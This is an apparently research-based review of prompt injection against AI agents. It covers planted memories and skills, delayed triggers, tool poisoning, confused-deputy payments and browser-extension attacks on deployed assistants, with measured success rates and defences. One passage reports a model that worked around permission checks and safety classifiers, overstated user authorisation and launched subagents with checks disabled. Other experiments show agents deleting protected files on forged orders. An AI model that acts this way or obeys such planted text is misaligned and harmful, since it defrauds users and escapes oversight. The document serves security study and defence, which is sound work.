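In one case with a missing detail, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent asked for the ID of a private code repository and a collaborator's name, gave the collaborator access, and then returned the coffee shops. The user had supplied accurate information and received a useful answer, and neither amounted to permission. (The simulated user was cooperative by design, and a real one might have wondered what a repository had to do with coffee.)

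The rise from 8.8% to 39.2% doesn't measure the effect of storage alone, because Li and colleagues worded the direct and stored attacks differently, whereas Szczepaniak and colleagues used matched pairs. Li and colleagues also told agents with memory to review it at the start of each request, and told all agents not to ask the user for details before calling a tool. These instructions make it easier for planted text to return and take effect.

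The averages also combine very different results from individual models. Planted instructions succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.2% of direct tests, 25.3% of tests with memory and 92.6% of tests with skills. Llama-3.3-70B followed 42.0% of the instructions in its history but none of those in skills. Some models may have low rates because they use memory and skills poorly. Li and colleagues raise this possibility for the small models they tested separately.

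A model could resist attacks without being less useful. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed almost the same share of users' tasks (65.2% and 66.0%), but attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time against Gemini and 11.2% of the time against Qwen.

### Time, logic and second attempts

Li and colleagues also varied the condition, testing 50 cases of each type with the instructions in the conversation history. When the condition was the use of a particular tool, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against both Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash. With a time condition, the rates were 88.0% for Plus and 82.0% for Flash. With a condition that combined two cues, they were 78.0% and 72.0%.

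For the time condition, the model matched the planted instruction to a phrase about time in the user's later message, such as a five o'clock deadline, rather than to a clock. The combined condition similarly depended on two phrases in one message. The tests therefore show that models respond readily to cues in a user's words, but not that they can watch for a date. The results don't include later messages without the cue, so they don't show how often models would have followed the instruction too early. Each message contained a real request as well as the cue, so a planted instruction evidently doesn't need an idle moment, such as a sign-off, to take effect.

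An attack that fails at first may succeed later if its text is still stored. The main benchmark had both requests in the same session. For runs in which the two Qwen models had stored the text without causing harm, Li and colleagues then made another request in a new session. Among runs where Qwen3.5-Plus had written a planted instruction to memory, the share in which the attack succeeded at least once rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. For false facts in memory, it rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. For instructions planted in skills, it rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

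More than three quarters of the memory-based instructions that had failed at first worked in the new session. Perhaps the agent relied more on its memory once the earlier conversation was gone.

Separating the planted text from its trigger gave only partial protection. Li and colleagues added harmless requests between the two, for up to 20 interactions in all. The success rate of false facts against Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when they were planted in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when they were planted in skills.

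The attacks also worked in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with tools that really searched the web, edited files and queried databases in isolated workspaces. They succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but the two models had different weaknesses. Planted instructions succeeded in 46.0% of cases with Qwen and 18.0% with DeepSeek, whereas false facts succeeded in 60.0% and 74.0%. The problem is therefore not limited to simulated tools, although 50 tasks of each type are too few for precise rates.

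### What the defences changed

Li and colleagues compared three defences on four models, with 450 cases per model. Without a defence, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. Adding general advice to the agent's prompt, such as to treat the current request as the main guide to what to do next, reduced the success rate to 21.4%. A guard model that attached warnings to suspicious tool outputs reduced it to 19.8%.

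The lowest attack success rate, 16.4%, came from a guard that also examined proposed changes to memory and skills and could block them. This makes sense because a write is visible before the stored instruction is due, and a user who asked for a summary probably didn't ask for a new standing rule. The success rate still ranged from 11.3% to 22.2% across models, and for Qwen3.5-Flash, the guard that only attached warnings did slightly better.

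### A false fact needs no conditional instruction

A planted rule specifies an action and when to take it, and it works only if the model accepts an instruction from someone without authority. With a planted fact, the user still decides what to do and when, and the attacker changes only a detail, such as an account number.

In one simulated case, a user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. In the direct test, the model asked for confirmation before deleting. When an attacker had earlier replaced the product's saved ID, the model used the correct tool to carry out the user's request but deleted the wrong product.

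This helps explain why a model can resist one kind of attack and not the other. When the planted text was in the conversation history, attacks on Qwen3.5-Flash succeeded with 13.0% of instructions and 80.0% of false facts. Across all seven models, agents with a memory or skills stored false facts less often than instructions (68% against 83%), but the false facts they stored led to a successful attack more often (73% against 43%).

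Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 45.6% for false facts, but this average includes the direct test. Without the direct test, the rates are 56.1% for false facts and 32.9% for ordinary planted instructions.

The second design assumption was that if a system checks an instruction when it first reads it, it need not check again when the instruction's condition comes true. The matched pairs give good evidence that some agents rely on this assumption. Grok-4.20 never acted on an immediate instruction but often carried out the same instruction when it was tied to a condition that later came true. SecAlign shows the same gap in a model that developers had trained specifically to resist injection. Neither result shows how often a model noticed the instruction at the trigger turn and rejected it, because a model that had forgotten the instruction would also not act on it.

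The assumption is worded too narrowly to cover false facts. The supplier's bank details contain no condition, so a detector for conditional instructions would miss them, and a scheduler that recorded the author of every rule would have no rule to record. The assumption should be stated more broadly, as the belief that if the system accepted a statement when it read it, it can rely on that statement for any later use. Accepting the bank details was reasonable when the owner only wanted a summary, since an accurate summary should include them. Using them as the destination for a payment requires better evidence, which scanning the same sentence again won't provide.

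## How text gains authority as it passes between components

The supplier's bank details pass through a file tool, the assistant's notes and the memory tool before they reach the payment tool. Each component passes them on under its own name, so less information about who wrote them reaches the next one. A system that relies on the third design assumption gives text the authority of whatever component delivered it, so it can give the bank details too much authority at any of these steps.

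### One channel for instructions and data

The harness can distinguish the developer's text, the user's text and tool output because it combined them. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has, but the model processes them like any other token in the sequence.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. In ordinary software, a permission check can stop a request before the software carries it out, whereas a role marker only changes how likely different outputs are, by an amount that depends on the model's training.

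An outsider usually can't forge a role marker, because the host application sets the roles, but can write in a document that the message comes from an administrator. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that such a claim is just more tokens, and that a model can't verify it from the text alone.

Developers train their models to give weight to the markers. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message roles much like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec. They used examples of conflicts between messages of different rank to train a model to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent. SecAlign also relies on training, while Microsoft's Spotlighting changes the input, marking outside text with delimiters or encodings.

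All of these methods sort text by its position in the prompt, and they protect the user only when that position reflects who wrote the text. They also require that data contain no legitimate instructions. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, argue that this second condition fails for an agent that loads skills, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

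### How much weight the labels carry

Leong tested whether a model's internal state contains information about where text came from, using probes, which are small classifiers that take the numbers inside the model as input. On four open-weight models, the probes identified which of four kinds of source a passage had with 97.5–100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters.

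The markers are therefore easy for these models to detect. Leong also tried to establish whether they govern what the models do, but the attempts were inconclusive. Pushing the internal state of seven models towards or away from a given source changed none of 1,895 outputs, but this experiment recorded only whether the reply mentioned the deletion tool.

Leong also tested behaviour directly by putting two records in an agent's memory. One was an instruction to preserve some files, and the other was a forged notice that claimed high authority and instructed the agent to delete them. The system prompt didn't forbid deletion. With one fixed notice, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the claim to authority, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62% respectively. Anthropic's models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials with forged authority.

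When prompt wording varies, the measured success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. Leong ran 50 different prompts on 29 models, for a total of 14,294 trials. The rule set in advance counted a deletion only if the call named the protected folder, and the average success rate under that rule was 1.21%. The rate was 12.9% if calls on a parent folder also counted, and 20.2% if any deletion counted. Deleting a parent folder also deletes the protected one, so 12.9% seems the most sensible figure, although Leong chose that rule after seeing the data.

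Telling models in the prompt to check the record first worked well for some of them, but unlike an enforced barrier, this defense can depend on how the instruction is worded. GPT-5.4 deleted the files in all 150 trials without such an instruction and in none with it. GPT-4.1 mini's deletions fell from 150 to 6 with one version of the instruction but stayed at 150 with another, which was longer and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request.

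The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that GPT-4.1 mini recognised the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files anyway. Leong withdrew this claim in October. The original scoring had searched the replies for keywords that suggested suspicion, so it also counted sentences in which the model said it had found no sign of forgery. Two other models judged 150 replies from a repeat of the experiment and did not agree on any case in which GPT-4.1 mini had called the notice fabricated. Models did sometimes express doubt and still delete the files, but this accounted for only 25 of 509 deletions in a fully logged run.

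### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them for an attacker who lacks them. In the supplier case, the assistant is the deputy.

The payment tool receives an account number, an amount and the assistant's credential, which is genuine because the owner gave the assistant permission to pay suppliers. The tool can check that the credential hasn't expired and that the amount is within a limit, but not who chose the account number, because the request doesn't include that information. The attacker doesn't steal a password, and the payment log shows an authorised agent paying a real invoice.

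In a small test of this problem by Leong, a monitor outside the model checked each deletion against a token that limited which files the agent could touch. The monitor worked as coded, but a deputy with a valid token still caused deletions within the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials. Checking a credential shows that the deputy is allowed to act, but not whose wishes it is carrying out.

In conventional software, a programmer can usually fix a confused deputy, for instance by making it check the requester's own permissions before each action. David C argues that no fix can remove the confusion from an LLM, and repeats a rule from a discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's document would then lose access to the payment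 tool.

That rule would work well on the day of the summary. Three weeks later, the assistant is processing the owner's request and a note from its own memory, and neither is obviously a stranger's text. The harness could apply the rule then only if it had kept a record of where the note's text came from, which the memory writer left out.

### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024, lets an agent use tools that run on somebody else's server. For each tool, the server sends a name, a description and a list of inputs, and the harness puts these in the context so the model can choose among the tools.

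An agent relies on the server to send a tool description that only describes the tool. Nothing enforces this, so whoever runs the server can add instructions to the description. Those instructions will be in the agent's context even during tasks that don't use the tool. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer described this attack in 2025 and called it tool poisoning.

A tool's output may contain an attacker's text even when the operator is honest. An email tool, for example, returns whatever strangers have sent. The harness can verify that the output came from the email tool, but this doesn't establish that the contents are true or that the sender is allowed to instruct the assistant.

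How often an agent obeys such text varies with the kind of tool it uses. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

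These figures also suggest that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts:

$$1-(1-0.178)^{10} \approx 0.86$$

After 200 attempts, the real rate was still lower than that, so some targets must have resisted almost every attempt, while others presumably gave way quickly. Repetition matters for stored text because each time the agent retrieves a planted note, the attack can get another attempt without further effort from the attacker.

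### Third-party skills

Users mostly get skills from other people, often through public marketplaces, and few read the files closely. The agent treats a skill as a procedure the user chose to install, but usually nobody has checked whether every line in it serves that user.

Schmotz and colleagues measured the consequences in a benchmark of 202 pairs of attacks and tasks across 23 skills. They added a malicious instruction to an otherwise legitimate skill and ran the task in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. Some instructions are harmful in any setting, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. Others are harmful only in some contexts. For example, an instruction to back up every edited presentation to an outside server is good practice if the company runs the server, but it lets an attacker who runs the server steal the files.

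With no other guidance, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions. These rates are hard to interpret, because an agent might reasonably follow an installed skill's instruction to make backups. Schmotz and colleagues therefore also ran the tests with a system prompt policy that prohibited the action. On average across three models, the rate fell from 46.8% to 26.1%, so agents still broke a clear rule from a higher-ranking source about a quarter of the time.

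When the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's short description, which the harness puts in the system prompt, the attack's success rate under the forbidding policy rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, nearly as high as without the policy. (The paper's prose gives a slightly smaller increase than its table does.) An increase would be expected if text gains authority from its position, but the attacker had also added a sentence, so repetition may account for some of the effect.

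For the instructions that no agent should ever follow, the benchmark gives these rates:

| Model | Followed in a single run | Followed in at least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
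| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The first column covers 82 attacks. The second covers 36, with each instruction placed at five different points in the skill file. Most models did worse when the attacker had five chances, so an attacker who can try several versions has an advantage that a single-run figure doesn't show. Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, resisted best, so larger models evidently aren't always more resistant. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

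Hiding the harmful step in a script that the skill told the agent to run also raised the attack success rate, from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for the others. This was partly because many agents ran the script without reading it.

Schmotz and colleagues also asked models to screen skills before installation. The screeners approved 88–99% of clean skills and rejected most of the poisoned ones. But most screeners still rejected a context-dependent skill even when given a policy that permitted the action. Their decisions seem to have depended more on how the instruction looked than on whether anyone had authorised it. A company that relied on these screeners would lose some skills it had good reason to use.

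An installed skill is already persistent state, so this attack doesn't need the agent to write anything to memory. The results cover what an agent does with a poisoned skill, but not how often people install one.

### Messages between agents

Developers often split a large task among several agents. Suppose the owner's assistant asks a helper agent to read the supplier's document, and the helper replies that the supplier has a new account number. The assistant receives only this statement, not the document. It has no apparent reason to doubt its own helper, and nothing checks what the helper was reading when it wrote the statement.

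In a simple case of this, the separate memory managers that Pulipaka and colleagues tested stored false memories that the assistant had repeated in its replies. A filter checking the manager's input for the attack text would have found nothing.

Agents also pass on permissions, and here too the receiving agent depends on the sender's account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during monitored use by the company's own staff, Mythos sometimes worked around broken permission checks or safety classifiers, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and no attacker was involved. But a subagent that receives an exaggerated permission can't check it against the user's words unless the harness passes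 those on.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An attacker who can write to one agent in a team could exploit this by having that agent tell the others that the owner has already approved something.

The attacker may not need to claim approval. In one of Leong's experiments, the message was a casual request from a colleague, who gave no title and explained that the folder held old files. All ten models deleted the files, each in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials. Six of them, including both Claude models, complied more often than they had with the forged notice. When the message was a neutral note with no request, eight of the ten never deleted anything. Following the colleague's request wasn't clearly wrong, since the system prompt permitted deletion and there was no recorded instruction to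 keep the files. The request also came from stored text, not from a live agent. Still, the results suggest that a plausible reason, which messages between agents often include, may work better for an attacker than a display of rank.

### The interface between the application and the agent

An agent's host application passes the user's request to the model. If the application mistakenly sends an attacker's request under the user's role, training the model to rank roles correctly won't help.

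Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets the model read pages and act in accounts where the user is signed in. It takes some commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, where the user's other extensions may also be able to run scripts. In April 2026, the security firm LayerX showed that Claude for Chrome trusted any command from that site without checking which script had sent it. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

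Manifold Security, another security firm, reported in July that the gap was still open. The nine tasks start when the user clicks a button on claude.ai. Browsers label each click to show whether a person or a script made it, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the label, so another extension could fake a click and start a task. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Anthropic's earlier fix had changed which requests outsiders could make but hadn't stopped them from making requests.

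By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version, confirmed the missing check, and reported no patch as of 14 July. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report, saying an earlier one already covered the underlying problem.

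This is unusually clear evidence for the third assumption. The extension treated real and fake clicks alike. Both start the same task through the same channel, and they differ only in who is behind them. Manifold got the same result with Opus, Sonnet and Fable, as expected if the fault lies outside the model.

Other products had similar faults. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes how researchers at Forever Security used one browser extension to reach the built-in assistants of five products, including Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Each assistant accepted commands from a single trusted web page, and the extension inserted code into that page. In four of the five products, the extension could direct what the assistant did.

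Forever Security's demonstration in November 2026 also defeated the approval step. Claude Dispatch was a feature for sending tasks to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the user's computer. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), a script on the user's claude.ai page asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the package, then went ahead after a follow-up message that also appeared to come from the user. Claude asked for permission, but the request appeared on the page the script controlled, and the script clicked "Allow".

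The model's caution was sensible, but its question could reach only the attacker. An approval step protects users only if it reaches them through a channel the attacker doesn't control. These attacks were all research demonstrations, and each requires a malicious or compromised extension in the user's browser. Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman argues that other Claude features let a web page direct an agent on the user's computer in the same way.

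### What developers' robustness figures cover

Anthropic's published figures for resistance to prompt injection have improved quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts at each target succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, compared with 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8.

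Two newer releases continued the trend. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Opus 5.5, which followed on 22 September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't show that attacks never succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and they can keep refining whichever approach comes closest to working.

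A good score also may not carry over to a different kind of test. In Leong's main experiment with forged authority, GPT-5.5 never deleted the files. In another experiment, where a shorter record appeared in a user message, the model deleted them in all 150 trials. A developer who had run only the main experiment would have concluded that the model was safe. The wording and the role both differed between the experiments, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

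The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides its injection tests into external red teaming, coding, computer use and browser use. It has no heading for memory, or for instructions that take effect in a later turn or session. Individual tests may include a delay, but a low attack success rate under these headings doesn't establish a low rate for stored attacks. SecAlign, for example, stopped immediate attacks but left the model open to some conditional ones.

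Injection tests also don't cover faults in the host application that make an attacker's request look like the user's own. The outcome then depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests from users. Anthropic tested this in coding and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A model can therefore get better at ignoring instructions from third parties and still be easy to misuse for anyone who can pose as its user.

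### Whether the flaw is inherent in language models

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, where the usual fix works because the database engine already treats commands and data differently. LLMs lack that distinction, and detecting attacks, training the model to prefer real instructions and marking outside text are all attempts to add it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection, and advises organisations not to use an LLM where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

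OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, expected that nobody could build a browser extension like Claude for Chrome safely. A year later, Anthropic took the extension out of beta and offered it on all paid plans, as GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports.

The main evidence against this pessimism is that attack success rates have fallen. If the shared channel made these attacks unavoidable in practice, training shouldn't have been able to reduce their success rate to zero in 129 browser scenarios. The recent attacks on Claude for Chrome partly support Willison's warning, but they exploited ordinary, fixable software around the model. Manifold's researchers said one more line of code would reject the fake clicks.

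David C and Anthropic can both be right. David C's claim is about guarantees, and nothing in the architecture rules out the next attack, even if the model resisted the last thousand. Anthropic's figures measure how often attacks succeed, which training can clearly reduce. The remaining dispute is over how low that rate has to be before an organisation can treat it as safe, and the answer depends on the application. A 2% success rate after 15 attempts might be tolerable for an assistant that only summarises web pages, but it would be alarming for one that can pay invoices, since an attacker can send documents to thousands of firms.

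Developers could also change the architecture so that a model receives outside text through a separate input, or with a numerical mark on every token that nobody can imitate by typing. This would remove one weakness of role markers, that attackers can write text resembling them. But the models Leong probed already had nearly perfect information about which marked section a passage came from, so a clearer mark may achieve little unless training also makes the model act on it. Designers can get firmer guarantees by restricting the model's actions with outside controls that don't depend on how the model interprets the text.

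Memory also complicates any scheme that sorts text into instructions and data. An assistant's notes may include both a standing instruction from the owner, such as "always pay invoices on a Friday", and the supplier's account number. Marking the whole memory as data stops the owner's instruction from working, while marking it all as instructions gives the owner's authority to anything an attacker has planted there. The harness can mark each note separately only if it recorded who supplied the note's content when the assistant wrote it.

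## Attacks on deployed products

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the model, the prompts and the tools. Such laboratory tests can measure an attack success rate, but only under those conditions. A working demonstration on a live product shows that an attack can get past a company's actual safeguards, though researchers usually run it only a few times and on their own accounts. Evidence that real attackers use a technique is a third level, and it doesn't necessarily show that any attempt succeeded.

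Stored attacks have reached all three levels. The clearest evidence of real use concerns companies that wanted assistants to recommend them.

### ChatGPT's saved memories

In May 2024, Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. The attack was unreliable at this stage. *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that the version using web browsing had worked at least two or three times and describes a version with a delayed trigger as "flaky".

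A month later, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more damaging demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document, and text in it leads the model to save an instruction with its memory tool. ChatGPT loads its memories into every new conversation, where the saved instruction makes the model add an image, which can be invisible, to its replies and put the conversation's text into the image's web address. When the app fetches the image, the attacker's server receives that text.

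The leak depended on an ordinary software fault. Rehberger reported in April 2023 that images could carry data out of ChatGPT, and OpenAI added a check on web addresses that December. But each app had to run the check itself, and at first only the web version did. The macOS app came out in 2024 without it, and OpenAI fixed the app that September.

The fix blocked the route for sending data out but did not change the memory tool. Rehberger wrote at the time that a website could still get ChatGPT to store arbitrary memories. In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues still planted false memories on the live ChatGPT site.

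Two of the three design assumptions failed here. Text on a stranger's page could trigger the memory tool, as though the text had the authority of the conversation it arrived in. ChatGPT then treated the saved instruction as trustworthy in every later conversation because the instruction was in its own memory. OpenAI's change corrected neither fault. A similar change wouldn't protect the owner in the supplier case, where the assistant sends the money through a payment tool that the owner wants it to use.

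Rehberger also built a version that kept contacting a central server for new instructions, so an attacker could change the task long after planting it, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compare attacks like this to malware and divide them into seven stages. Memory poisoning is the stage that makes an attack persist, and remote control is the next.

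Rehberger and Manuel Herrador later wrote a journal paper on SpAIware, which papers on newer tests, such as *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), cite. In 2025, Rehberger adapted the attack to Windsurf, a coding editor that also saves memories automatically. According to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the hostile text could arrive in source code or a bug report. The security company Radware also attacked ChatGPT, using a shared file. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the planted memory made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering any question. Radware got data out through both images and OpenAI's own servers, so blocking outside images would not have been enough.

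All of these are working demonstrations by researchers, and none of them identifies a victim.

### Gemini's delayed memory writes

Gemini had a safeguard that ChatGPT seemed to lack. It generally didn't call sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this safeguard with a delayed trigger, reported the problem to Google in December 2024 and published it in early 2025.

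In Rehberger's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red), the user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include a conditional instruction in the summary, followed by a question to the user. When the user gives an ordinary answer, such as "yes", Gemini treats it as a request to save the attacker's false details about the user. Rehberger then asked Gemini for the user's age, and it gave the false age from memory.

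This is the most direct failure of the second assumption on a live product. The safeguard applied when Gemini read the document, but nothing checked the instruction again when the user's reply met its condition. The other two assumptions also failed: by the time the user replied, the instruction was part of Gemini's own summary, and Gemini later retrieved the false age as a fact about the user.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. It had some reason to, since the attack needed the user to keep talking, the instruction was visible in the middle of the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link whenever it saved a memory. A false age also does little harm. Low ratings would be harder to defend for an assistant that can use its memories to make payments.

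Rehberger first noticed the delayed technique in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Gemini was then called. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes the general weakness as a confused deputy. Google responded to an earlier attack that leaked data this way by restricting how Gemini displays links. Techzine reports that Google did nothing further about delayed instructions once there was no known way left to leak data. OpenAI had made much the same choice with ChatGPT.

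In April 2026, Adam Gavish of Google's generative AI security team wrote that indirect prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

### A travel assistant on Amazon's platform

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a different component, the process that writes a summary when a session ends. For *When AI Remembers Too Much*, the team built a travel chatbot that could book trips and read websites. They used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for companies building their own agents.

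The victim asks the chatbot to read a page about national parks that contains hidden text from the attacker. The chatbot answers normally. At the end of the session, a model summarises the conversation, including everything the web tool returned. The hidden text imitates the markup that separates the conversation from the summariser's instructions, so the model treats part of the page as an instruction and copies it into the summary. Amazon's default prompt tells the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably helps the attacker.

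Days later, the victim books a flight. Bedrock has added the stored summary to the new session's system instructions. The chatbot makes the booking correctly and also sends the details to the attacker's server through the tool it uses to read web pages.

The attacker's text therefore gained authority at each step, starting as a tool's output and ending up among the system instructions. The first and third assumptions failed in a process that Amazon supplies by default. Developers can set Bedrock to keep these memories for up to a year.

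Amazon replied that customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails, the platform's filter, with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42, which had left Guardrails off, agreed that the filter and an optional check on user input can stop this particular attack, and it didn't call the problem a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon made no changes as a result of the report. There was no victim, because the chatbot and its user were part of the experiment, but the platform was real, so the case falls somewhere between the first two levels of evidence. Customers who accept the default prompts and leave the filter off may be exposed to the same attack.

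### Companies that plant recommendations

Many websites have a button for summarising the page with AI. The button opens the visitor's assistant through a link that contains a prompt. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies had also used this prompt to ask the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Several may simply have installed a ready-made tool, since Microsoft traced the practice to free software that its makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

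Outsiders used these attacks against ordinary people and specifically targeted the assistants' memory. But Microsoft counted attempts, and its report has no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance director who signs a bad contract is hypothetical.

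The affected component is the link that fills in the user's message. The assistant receives the company's words in the user role, although the user agreed only to a summary. This is a simple case of the third assumption, and the first assumption then applies to whatever the assistant saves. Labels based on message roles, like those of Zhan and colleagues, would mark the company's request as the user's own. But the application has the information needed to distinguish a prompt filled in by a link from one that somebody typed.

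Microsoft says it has added several protections to its Copilot assistant, including filters for known attacks and a page where users can view and delete memories. In multiple cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The links also targeted other companies' assistants, which those changes don't cover.

Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to manipulating search results. The comparison seems about right for a cooking site that wants more visitors. A planted recommendation for an investment platform or a source of medical advice could do much more harm, and Microsoft found prompts from both fields. It also points out that a site may have a comments section, so an assistant that remembers the site as an authority might give a stranger's comment more weight than it deserves.

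### What researchers found on the open web

In March 2026, Unit 42 published an analysis of hostile instructions it had detected on live websites. The table shows what an AI system would do if it followed them. Unit 42 gives shares of its detections but not the total number.

| Intended result | Share of detections |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destruction of data | 14.2% |
| Approval of content that a moderator should reject | 9.5% |
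| Refusal to process the page | 8.1% |
| Promotion of a site | 8.1% |
| Unauthorised payments | 6.2% |
| Other | 24.8% |

Unit 42 reports 9.5% for content moderation in its text but 5.5% in its chart. The higher figure is probably correct, because the percentages then add up to 99.5%.

Promotion was only slightly more common than attempts to take money in this collection. The comparison is rough, since Unit 42's category for promotion includes phishing sites, and "other" includes both fake reviews and attempts to extract private information. The labels also describe the effect of obeying an instruction, which may differ from the writer's motive. One page included commands to delete files, apparently to keep automated scrapers away.

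Unit 42 described twelve of the pages in detail. Four tried to make an agent spend money, one of them by sending $5,000 to an account the attackers controlled. None of the twelve tried to plant anything in memory. Unit 42 also found a page with 24 hidden prompts meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer, but had no confirmed case of this working against a deployed system.

Google reached a less alarming conclusion in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They sorted the matches with Gemini and then checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI systems away. Only a small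 number aimed to steal data, and these were unsophisticated.

Unit 42 wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising the technique, while Google saw mostly experiments. Both accounts can be true, because there can be some serious attacks among many crude attempts. Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be small.

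Other security companies have found more attempts at theft. Forcepoint reported ten new hostile texts in the same week as Google (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). The attackers' aims included financial fraud and the theft of API keys, the passwords that programs use (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*). Zscaler documented two campaigns, one posing as software documentation to run a payment scam and the other as a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them (Infosecurity Magazine, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

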